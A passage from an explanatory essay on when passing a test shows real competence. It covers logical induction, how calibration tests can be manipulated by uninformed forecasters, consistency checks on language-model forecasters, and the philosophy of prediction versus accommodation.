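One algorithm in the series shows why this matters. It adapts *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised scheme from 1964 that predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter programs. The original scheme has no time limit, so here it would settle on the program that searches for proofs, which is accurate but far too slow. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the adapted version, which first works out the true answers to a small number of early questions. It then draws random programs,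 short ones more often, until one quickly reproduces all those answers, and uses that program to answer the current question. The programs may flip coins, so they can express probabilities.

There was a good reason to expect this to work. Suppose a program does well in general but gives poor probabilities for the Benford sentences. A version that outputs "true" 30.1% of the time on those sentences, and is otherwise the same, is a little longer, but its advantage grows with every Benford sentence and should eventually outweigh the penalty for its extra length.

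The author reports that the algorithm passes the weak test but probably fails the full one. The likely failure comes from the search, which keeps only programs that get the whole run of answers right and so rewards them for making their answers depend on one another.

Suppose a linking sentence says that an early Benford sentence and a much later one are either both true or both false, and it comes up before the program has time to settle either of them. Both are true with probability 0.301² and both false with probability 0.699², so the linking sentence should get a probability of about 58%. By the time the later sentence comes up, the program can compute the early one. If its answer to the linking sentence was wrong, the search will discard the program whatever it outputs now, so its answer to the later sentence matters only if the linking answer was right. If the early sentence is true,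 the program therefore outputs "true" for the later sentence whenever it output "true" for the linking sentence, which is 58% of the time. If the early sentence is false, it reverses its linking answer and outputs "true" 42% of the time. The correct figure is 30% in both cases, because the linking answer was chosen at random and contains no information about the later sentence.

This failure is less firmly established than the theorem about the counting algorithm. A commenter found a gap in the first version of the example, and the author repaired it by limiting the questions to later Benford sentences and linking sentences. The discussion contained no finished proof of either the pass on the weak test or the failure on the full one. A separate post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015), gives a concrete case in which the approach converges to the wrong probabilities for the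 output of a simple program. Another post with the same title suggests a repair that avoids "trying to stay consistent with its past dumber self".

Nobody stored log₁₀(2) in this algorithm. Its search finds the number on the weak test, so the pass is natural by the usual standard. But the algorithm appears to lose this ability when the same sentences are mixed with related ones. A natural pass is therefore weaker evidence when the test questions are identified for the system than when the system has to recognise them itself.

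### One criterion from which other properties follow

An algorithm can pass the generalised Benford test and still give inconsistent answers to related questions. Probabilities are *coherent* if every provable sentence gets 1, every disprovable sentence gets 0, and the probability of A always equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any program could pass their test and also converge to coherent probabilities. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced separate solutions to two parts of the wider problem, but no method that solved both at once. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research.)

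*Logical Induction* supplied a unified method later that year by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow *deductive process* publishes more proved theorems every day. *Traders* are programs that compute what to buy and sell from the prices so far. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n is at most polynomial in n.

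A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 on the first nine shares. From then on, each share it buys is certain to be worth $1, so it gains 50 cents a day forever. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

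The paper proves that a program can meet the criterion. Its algorithm combines more and more traders into one "trading firm", giving each a fixed budget and a smaller weight than the one before. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

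Such prices always exist because traders must react to prices continuously, without sudden jumps. If jumps were allowed, traders could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so there would be no price at which they didn't trade.

The paper derives calibration, coherence and frequencies from the criterion, which mentions none of them. For each property, it describes a trader that would profit if the property failed.

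To see why the prices become coherent, suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2 but takes too long to run. Exactly one of the three sentences saying which number it returns is true, so their prices should add to $1. If the total keeps rising above $1.05, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the answer arrives and keep at least 5 cents, without knowing in advance which sentence is true. The prices must therefore eventually add to about $1, possibly long before anyone can run the program.

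The argument for frequencies is similar. If the sentences in a sequence are true with frequency p and no efficient trading rule can pick out a subset with a different frequency, the prices must tend to p. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying below p or selling above it. For example, the price of "this very late digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents if such digits are as unpredictable as they seem. If the Benford sentences are unpredictable in the same sense, the theorem also applies to them, and their prices tend to log₁₀(2).

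Calibration follows in a limited form. If the fraction of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it must converge to about 80%. But it may not converge. For example, suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block make the same claim about whether one hard-to-compute digit of π is even. A sensible reasoner gives each sentence 50%, but at the end of each block, about 90% or more of all the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the reasoner appears badly calibrated. The paper also notes that calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner can achieve it by cheating.

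A form of inductive generalisation also follows. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems whose proofs are very long, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. In the example of the slow program, the reasoner becomes nearly certain, for each input, that the output is 0, 1 or 2. But if no single proof covers all inputs, its probability that this holds for every input stays below 1. No computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can always become certain of a general rule from its instances.

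The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. The authors designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. Someone patching a system to pass a list of tests would expect to need a separate patch for each, so getting ten properties from resistance to exploitation is evidence of a general method. The result is less surprising given that ruling out exploitation by any efficient trader already covers an infinite family of checks, and each proof uses the traders that perform one of them. The condition is still much harder to satisfy than any finite list of checks.

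The authors call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Changing the prices on finitely many days

One of the paper's theorems shows that these guarantees imply little about any particular test. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In the paper's example, a logical inductor remains one after its price for every sentence on the 23rd day is changed to 0, even though its answers that day are useless.

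The proof starts with a trader that exploits one of the two markets. A second trader for the other market is a copy of the first, with a small lookup table that stores the original prices for the altered days. Whenever the copy would consult an altered price, it uses the stored one instead. After the altered days, the two traders make identical trades, so their total worth can differ only by a fixed amount left over from the early days. A fixed amount cannot turn unlimited gains into limited ones, or limited losses into unlimited ones, so the copy exploits the second market.

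Now suppose that a tester asks questions for 1,000 days. Here are four systems the tester might face:

| Days 1 to 1,000 | From day 1,001 | Result on the test | Logical inductor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices from the paper's algorithm | The same algorithm | Depends on the questions | Yes |
| Stored correct answers | The algorithm's original prices | Perfect | Yes |
| 0 for every sentence | The algorithm's original prices | Every true sentence wrong | Yes |
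| Stored correct answers | 0 for every sentence | Perfect | No |

The second and fourth systems give identical answers throughout the test, but only one of them meets the criterion. The second and third both meet it but get very different test results. Therefore, no finite test can establish whether a system is a logical inductor, and a logical inductor's test answers may still have come from a table. The generalised Benford test has the same weakness, because changing M's answers to finitely many sentences does not change any limit.

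Adding a deadline, after which wrong answers would count against the system, would not fully solve the problem, because *Logical Induction* proves that no computable deadline works for every provable sentence. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Anyone could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a price that is still too low after its deadline. A provable sentence would end the first search, and an unprovable one would end the second, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so no program can compute such deadlines.

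Showing that a system meets either criterion therefore requires a proof from its code, like those the authors gave for their two algorithms.

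## Passing calibration and consistency tests without knowledge

Suppose it rains on alternate days for 100 days. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another gives 100% for every rainy day and 0% for every dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on half of the days with a 50% forecast, all of the days with a 100% forecast and none of the days with a 0% forecast.

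The two forecasters differ in their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The constant forecaster is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25, while the other scores 0.

### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part. The calibration part is the average of (p − f)² over all days, and the refinement part is the average of f(1 − f), where p is the day's forecast and f is the fraction of days with that forecast on which it rained. The constant forecaster's score of 0.25 is all refinement. *Resolution* is how much grouping the days by forecast lowers the refinement part, compared with putting them all in one group. The constant forecaster has a resolution of 0, and the perfect forecaster has 0.25, the highest possible here.

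Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure a forecaster's expertise by refinement. A forecaster who announces a 0% chance of rain before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. But all of that score is calibration error, and anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and score 0. Foster and Hart give a general procedure for such repairs. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), the repaired forecasts gain calibration while keeping the original forecaster's expertise. The procedure cannot help the constant forecaster, who has no calibration error to remove.

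Refinement on its own is also easy to fake. If a forecaster announces 50.01% one day, 50.02% the next, and so on, each day forms its own group, so no group mixes rainy and dry days. The refinement part is then 0, although the forecasts are useless. The full Brier score still reveals this, at about 0.25.

A calibration test can even prefer the less informative of two forecasters. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give an example in which each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. They list three sets of forecasts for the same ten days, to which the table adds Brier scores:

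| Forecasts | Passes calibration (margin 0.1) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities, 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day | Yes | 0.16 |
| A blurred version, always 60% or 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day | No | 0.20 |

The overconfident forecaster fails the test but has a better Brier score than the forecaster who blurs their probabilities. Jain and Perchet show that an informed expert can pass with any forecasts that merge the true probabilities in the right proportions, so an expert can also pass while hiding much of what they know.

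A good Brier score rules out simply repeating the base rate, but the forecaster may still have looked up the answers. If the 100 days are in the past, anyone with the weather records can score a perfect 0. The score is evidence of forecasting skill only if the forecaster could not have had access to the outcomes, as in contests on future events.

### Forecasts that are calibrated whatever happens

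The constant forecaster passed because it happened to rain on half the days. A forecaster who does not know the base rate can still pass.

A simple test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe how to pass it. The forecaster announces 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the frequency of rain and 0% whenever it is above. From the second day on, this means predicting a repeat of the previous day's weather. After 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, whatever the weather was. If it rained on alternate days, the forecaster was completely wrong on 99 of the 100 days.

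This trick fails the calibration test because it never rained on the days with a 100% forecast. The test requires the frequency of rain to be close to p on the days when the forecast was close to p, for every p that the forecaster uses often. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will eventually pass the test.

No fixed forecasting rule can pass the calibration test on every possible sequence. For any such rule, there is a sequence in which it rains exactly when the rule forecasts a chance of rain below 50%. Each forecast is then at least 50 percentage points from how often it rains on days with that forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can avoid this failure. Even if the weather depends on the rule and all past forecasts, it can't depend on a random draw that the forecaster hasn't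 made yet.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) lists several procedures that work. One, due to Foster, goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the scale into ten ranges (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and always announce the midpoint of one of them.
2. For each range, keep count of the rain that followed. If it has rained on 24 of the 50 days with a 35% forecast, the range's upper edge of 40% allows for only 20, so the range is too wet by 4 days. A range is too dry if rain has been rarer than its lower edge.
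3. If some range is neither too wet nor too dry, announce its midpoint.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring ranges of which the lower is too wet and the upper too dry. There must be such a pair, because the lowest range cannot be too dry and the highest cannot be too wet.
5. Pick one of the two midpoints at random, giving each a probability proportional to the *other* range's imbalance.

Suppose the 30–40% range is too wet by 4 days and the 40–50% range is too dry by 2. The forecaster announces 35% with probability 1/3 and 45% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the 35% forecast raises the imbalance of 4 by 0.6, and the 45% forecast lowers the imbalance of 2 by 0.6. Changing an imbalance x by c changes its square by 2xc + c². Weighted by their probabilities, the 2xc terms are +1.6 and −1.6, which cancel. On a dry day the changes are 0.4 in the opposite directions, and the 2xc terms cancel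 again.

Only the c² term remains, so the sum of the squared imbalances grows by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days the sum averages at most 10,000, so a forecaster who never looks at the sky has a typical imbalance of no more than about 100 days, or 1% of the period. Narrower ranges give closer calibration but take longer.

### Every test that is fair to the informed

A cleverer test may not do better, because in 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a whole class of tests has the same weakness. His argument resembles one that Sergiu Hart found for calibration in 1995 and wrote up in full in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022).

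We can treat the test as a game between the expert, who wants to pass, and a rainmaker, who chooses the process that produces the weather. If the expert knew this process, they could announce its probabilities and would probably pass, because the test rarely rejects the true probabilities. This holds even if the rainmaker picks the process at random, since a lottery over processes is itself a process with definite probabilities. So for any strategy the rainmaker might use, the expert has a reply that would probably pass.

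The *minimax theorem* of game theory reverses the order of the choices. If the expert has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, including randomised ones, then a single randomised strategy does almost as well against all of them. The expert can therefore use it without knowing the process. The rainmaker's options include every fixed sequence of wet and dry days, so the strategy probably passes whatever happens. If the test accepts the true probabilities 95% of the time, an expert who doesn't know them can pass very nearly 95% of the time. For calibration, Hart's version shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for ten percentage points and a million for one.

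Sandroni's theorem covers a test that meets these conditions:

- The verdict depends only on the outcomes and on the forecasts that the expert actually made as they unfolded.
- The tester reaches a verdict after a number of periods fixed in advance.
- An expert who announces the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever the true process is.

The ignorant expert must also know the test and be free to randomise. A test that such an expert can pass is called *manipulable*. Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result from tests with a fixed deadline to tests in which every rejection comes after some finite time, however long. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) reports that Eran Shmaya extended it in 2008 to tests that use infinitely many forecasts and outcomes, except for some that exist only as abstract sets.

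The theorem does not cover a test that requires a low Brier score. A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes cannot guarantee a score below 0.1, but neither can an expert who correctly gives each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance. The test therefore violates the condition that it be fair to informed forecasters. A tester who already knows that the outcomes are predictable can reasonably accept this unfairness.

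The general theorems are also less practical than Foster's procedure. Sandroni and Shmaya stress that they prove a strategy exists without showing how the expert could construct it.

### The price of catching an ignorant forecaster

One way to expose an ignorant expert is to require a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". For ten days of weather this takes 1,023 forecasts instead of ten, and for 100 days more than 10³⁰. The tester can then use forecasts about situations that have not arisen. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a test must use such forecasts if it can expose ignorant experts, is fair to informed ones, and makes its rejections in finite time.

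Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009). It starts from a list of sequences that includes a continuation of every possible beginning, such as all those in which rain eventually stops for good. For each listed sequence, the tester uses the theory to work out how long the weather must follow it before a later departure becomes very improbable. The data count against the theory if the weather follows a listed sequence for that long and then departs from it. The tester repeats this with ever stricter standards. If the theory is true, the chance that the data count against it at standard k is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. The tester rejects the theory only if the data count against it at every standard, so a true theory has no chance of rejection.

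An expert who draws a theory at random cannot avoid this trap on every sequence. The list is the same for all theories, so if the weather follows a listed sequence for long enough and then departs from it, that counts against nearly all the theories the expert might have drawn.

The test has two drawbacks. First, the tester can't set a deadline. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an ignorant expert can delay rejection by any fair test, even one that uses the complete theory, for as long as they choose. Second, the sequences that expose the expert may be very improbable. The expert can choose any finite list of processes, say 1,000, and be almost as safe from rejection as an informed expert if the true process is on the list.

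Alternatively, the tester can restrict the processes that the expert may announce. If everyone knows that each day has the same independent chance of rain, the expert must announce that chance on the first day and keep to it, and the tester can check it against the long-run frequency of rain. The minimax argument fails here because a lottery over such processes is not itself such a process. A week of rain makes it more likely that the lottery picked a high chance of rain, so the days are not independent. If the tester allows these lotteries too, the processes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of wet and dry days does not affect a sequence's probability. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that an ignorant expert can then pass any fair test with finite data, but not every test with infinite data. If the restriction wrongly excludes the true process, the tester will reject an expert who knows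 it.

A tester with several experts can compare them. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose *cross-calibration*, which groups days by the combination of forecasts that all the experts gave. In the example of alternate rain, the constant forecaster said 50% on the 50 days when the other said 100%, and it rained on all of them. The constant forecaster therefore fails this test, although it passes the ordinary calibration test. A true expert passes cross-calibration with probability 1. If a true expert is among those tested, a false one fails for all but a small set of processes, where "small" is meant in a topological sense and does not imply low probability. Feinberg and Stewart also propose a stricter version that stops several false experts from passing together when no true one is present, but it fails some true experts.

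The tester can also try to use a contract to keep ignorant experts away. But if expertise consists only of knowing the right probabilities, any contract that every informed expert would accept is also acceptable to every ignorant one. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, get a better result by defining an expert as someone who can find things out. In their example, a clinical trial has a 3/4 chance of success under one theory of the treatment and a 1/4 chance under another, and a pilot study points to the right theory three times out of four.

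Suppose the pilot study costs $1. The tester pays the expert $7.50. The expert then names the less likely result of the trial and pays back $16 if that result occurs. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely and cannot run the study expects to pay back $8, so refuses. An expert with the same opinion runs the study, which cuts the chance of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8 and the expected penalty to $6. After paying $1 for the study, the expert expects to gain 50 cents. But a charlatan who is confident in one of the theories will still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can keep out every charlatan.

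### Consistent answers from a false story

A tester of consistency doesn't need to know any outcomes, which makes the test attractive for questions about the distant future. The standard is the absence of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the theorem as a basis for testing and training language models. A model that passes has met every requirement of coherence that its answers could be checked against. (Logical induction uses a related idea, and calibration follows from it in the limit.)

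Answers of 100% or 0% taken from one complete but invented story meet this standard. There is no Dutch book against them, because every bet would break even if the story came true. But if the story settles ten yes-or-no questions about next year and is wrong about all of them, the ten answers and the ten about their negations each get the worst possible Brier score.

Keeping answers consistent with a story takes some ability, because the forecaster has to recognise when two questions mean the same thing and work out what the story implies about combinations of events. Passing a consistency test is evidence of that ability, but not of knowledge about next year. Stored answers would also pass, since a model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

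### Consistency checks on language models

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried such checks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since overtaken. They used 380 forecasting questions, most of them from an existing dataset, with 1,220 variants in all. Some pairs asked about an event and its negation, and other sets reworded one question. A third group asked for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record in successive years. The last group tested Bayes' rule, by which the probability of A given B, multiplied by the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, multiplied by the probability of A.

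The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A system can be inconsistent and still be competent. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. When they rotated or mirrored boards without pawns, which does not change who should win, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 0.6% of positions.

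Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency predicts accuracy. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all settled after the models' training data ended. From these they built sets of related questions for ten checks and asked the model each question separately. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A model failed a check if the profit was at least 0.01, about what a trader could make from a model that gave an event 50% and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from the website questions.

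More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. With all the checks combined, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and on how Paleka and colleagues measured violations. The correlation varied greatly between checks. One based on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on the website questions, while the negation check had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of models and attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks.

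A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten consistency checks, including negation and rewording. The forecaster fails the check that splits "P or Q" into two exclusive cases and the two on conditional probabilities, which would require half of 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, each of these three had a correlation of at least 0.63 with the Brier score. Of the other seven, only the check on "P and Q" had a correlation above 0.30. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, but it suggests choosing checks that a constant answer fails.

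### Patching the inconsistencies

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Its strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each rise comes from only about five more cases, so the experiment is weak evidence that the prompt made those two checks worse, but the improvement on negation did not appear to extend to them.

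Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic patch called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates related ones, collects the model's answers to all of them, and finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers. It then returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, both become 50%.

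They tested it on the small model GPT-4o-mini, with three of the ten checks. Consistency improved on the checks they patched, and improved further when they applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. They found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks. One would expect this pattern from a targeted patch, but the experiment was small because applying all ten checks four times would have cost about $2,500 per question.

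The adjusted probabilities are certain to beat the originals when the scores for all the related questions are added together, even though accuracy does not improve. In the example, two answers of 60% have a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not the event happens, and two answers of 50% have a total of 0.50. This small gain is certain only for the two answers together. On the original question alone, moving from 60% to 50% makes the forecast worse if the event happens.

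Andrews and Sarkar found in 2026 that incoherence persists in much newer models. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Their 14 questions for each stock covered every combination of four ranges. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. They measured incoherence as the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, which in this case is about 1.1 percentage points for each of the three. The average adjustment ranged from 0.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in largely the same order.

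GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions at once. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of its answers stayed the same over five repetitions. A model given related questions together can make its answers fit one another, so a tester who wants to know whether the answers come from one underlying view should ask the questions in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less coherent.

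Training may work where pat

ching the output did not. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty for answers open to a Dutch book. The training removed the incoherence and raised accuracy on factual questions above a control model's. But it also anchored the models to known answers, and much of the improvement on negations remained when the experimenters dropped the penalty and kept the anchor, so the gains are not evidence that consistency alone makes a model more accurate.

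The opposite order, in which forecasting skill comes first and consistency follows, has some support. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes well, but not for consistency. The model still committed fewer violations on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, which is closer to passing them naturally than any of the patches came.

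## When does fitting known results count as evidence?

Suppose one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence of results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both lists fit the 99 tosses equally well, but only the second person's success is a reason to bet on heads.

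The philosopher Patrick Maher devised this example, and his argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, is about how the list was produced. A person guessing at random would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so even someone who doubts that anybody can foresee coin tosses should suspect that the predictor has a reliable method. The person who watched the tosses could recite them with or without such a method.

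Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* a result if its author designed it to fit that result, and *predicts* the result if it fits without being designed to. A lookup table accommodates every answer in it. One criterion for a natural pass is therefore *provenance*, meaning whether the test's answers were used to make the system.

### Results that went into the theory

The order of events matters less than Maher's example suggests. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists still count this as strong support for his theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, therefore asks whether the theorist used a result to construct the theory, not whether anyone already knew it.

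One of his examples is the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. The general theory that light is a wave leaves this number open. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two slits and measure the pattern of fringes on a screen. If the slits are a distance d apart, the screen is a distance D away and the first fringe lies a distance X from the centre, the wavelength is

dX / √(X² + D²)

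With slits 0.1 mm apart, a screen 1 m away and a fringe at 5.9 mm, the wavelength comes to about 590 billionths of a metre. For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement determines the wavelength. But it is no reason to accept the theory, because a different measurement would have given a different wavelength.

Worrall calls this *conditional* support, and even a very bad theory can have it. Some creationists have held that God made the world in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. A convinced creationist can use the fossils to decide which version of creationism to hold, but the fossils give nobody else a reason to become a creationist.

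A known result also supports the general theory in two situations. In the first, the theory completed using that result also gets something else right. For example, once the two-slit experiment has fixed the wavelength, the wave theory gives the correct fringes for a single slit. In the second, the result follows from the theory's central idea without special adjustments. Copernicus's theory implies that Mars will periodically seem to move backwards across the sky, because the Earth overtakes Mars as both go round the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory needs an extra circle for Mars, with a size and speed chosen to match the observed motion.

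In the list version of `is_prime`, the author copied each of the five entries from the test. A perfect score therefore supports only the claim that, if the function is a list, these are its entries. The dividing function's answers follow from what a prime number is, whether or not the author had seen the test. For Worrall, seeing the answers matters only if the author needed them to write the function.

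The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses an example to argue that data can support a conclusion they were used to reach. A teacher calculates from every student's exam score that the class average is 1,121, and the scores support this conclusion as strongly as possible. Worrall replies that the conclusion is not a real hypothesis, because one reached in this way could never conflict with the scores. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, answers that someone might have guessed 1,121 without looking at the scores, and the same scores would then confirm the guess.

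Votsis is right about the example, but only because the scores cover every student. Provenance matters when people treat a pass as evidence about questions that were not on the test, so it likewise wouldn't matter for a lookup table that covered every question anyone would ever ask it.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain that a theory that follows known measurements too closely also fits the errors in them. This problem is called *overfitting*. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements and still miss the eleventh by a wide margin.

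The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a type of curve will predict new data. Take the curve of that type that fits the existing data best, and calculate

log(probability of the data if that curve is correct) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, so the curve with ten coefficients is worth choosing only if it makes the data more than e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable.

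In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Annie Accommodator builds a theory from all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers from the first part and then correctly predicts the rest. If an observer can calculate Akaike's estimate for both theories, Penny's correct predictions provide no further evidence. If the observer doesn't know what the theories are or how Annie and Penny arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the observer has no such evidence about Annie.

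On this account, knowing how a theory was produced is a substitute for inspecting the theory itself. A held-out test puts every system in Penny's position of predicting results without having had access to them. Such a test is most useful when the tester cannot see how the system works.

### The reply that only the fit matters

Many philosophers find it strange that a theory's history should affect how well the evidence supports it. Votsis imagines two scientists who arrive at the same theory. One builds it from one set of data and uses it to predict a second, equally good set, while the other does the reverse. If support depends on how the theory was built, they must disagree about which data support it, although they have the same theory and data. Worrall answers that each has one real success to report, so they agree on what matters, but they still disagree about which success it is.

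How a theory was developed can also be hard to establish. Votsis cites two letters in which Einstein wrote that he had used Mercury's orbit to choose between versions of his theory. If a theory's history decided whether a known result counted as evidence for it, those letters would weaken the evidence for general relativity without changing anything about the theory or the orbit.

Votsis looks instead at the structure of the hypothesis. Two parts of a hypothesis are *disjointed* if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and the same holds for their substantive consequences. Evidence for one part is then not evidence for the other. In a lookup table, for example, checking the entry for 17 doesn't help you judge the entry for 29. In the dividing function, the same few steps produce both answers, so a correct answer for one number is some evidence about the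 other.

This is a better account of what is wrong with a table, because it applies no matter who wrote the table or why. But testers can use it only if they can see how the parts of the system are connected. If they see only the answers, they have to rely on provenance.

The fact that a theory was fitted to known results does not always count against it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to fake data that match it. That motive is absent when the data came before the theory. A company that grades its own system on a secret test has a similar motive to fake its results.

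For trained models, provenance is a matter of degree. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a small image-recognition network to find breast cancer in tissue samples from one Dutch hospital. The network scored a randomly chosen cancerous sample higher than a healthy one 98% of the time on new slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from another hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

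Although the network had seen none of these images, Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most of a model's successes are closer to accommodation than to prediction, because training selected the model for the patterns that the new images share with the old ones. Their argument is a useful warning about held-out items that closely resemble the training data. But applied strictly, it would count against any system that learned a general rule from examples, since the rule also holds for those examples.

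### Rules shorter than their lists of answers

The philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them is then almost as credible about the 100th toss as the person who correctly predicted them. An irregular run of 99 tosses takes 99 bits to write down, but the rule "alternate, starting with tails" is equally short for 99 tosses or a million. Pizzochero and Ratti trace this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a pattern in a picture of 900 black and white dots is real if some description of the picture takes fewer than 900 bits.

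This suggests using *description length* as a criterion, because a rule much shorter than the list of answers it produces must capture some regularity in them. For a test of five numbers, the version of `is_prime` that lists answers and the version that divides are each roughly 100 characters long without indentation, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer either. Each further number adds about ten characters to the list and none to the dividing function.

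Targeted patches add length too. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) uses a standard formula for the total,

L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

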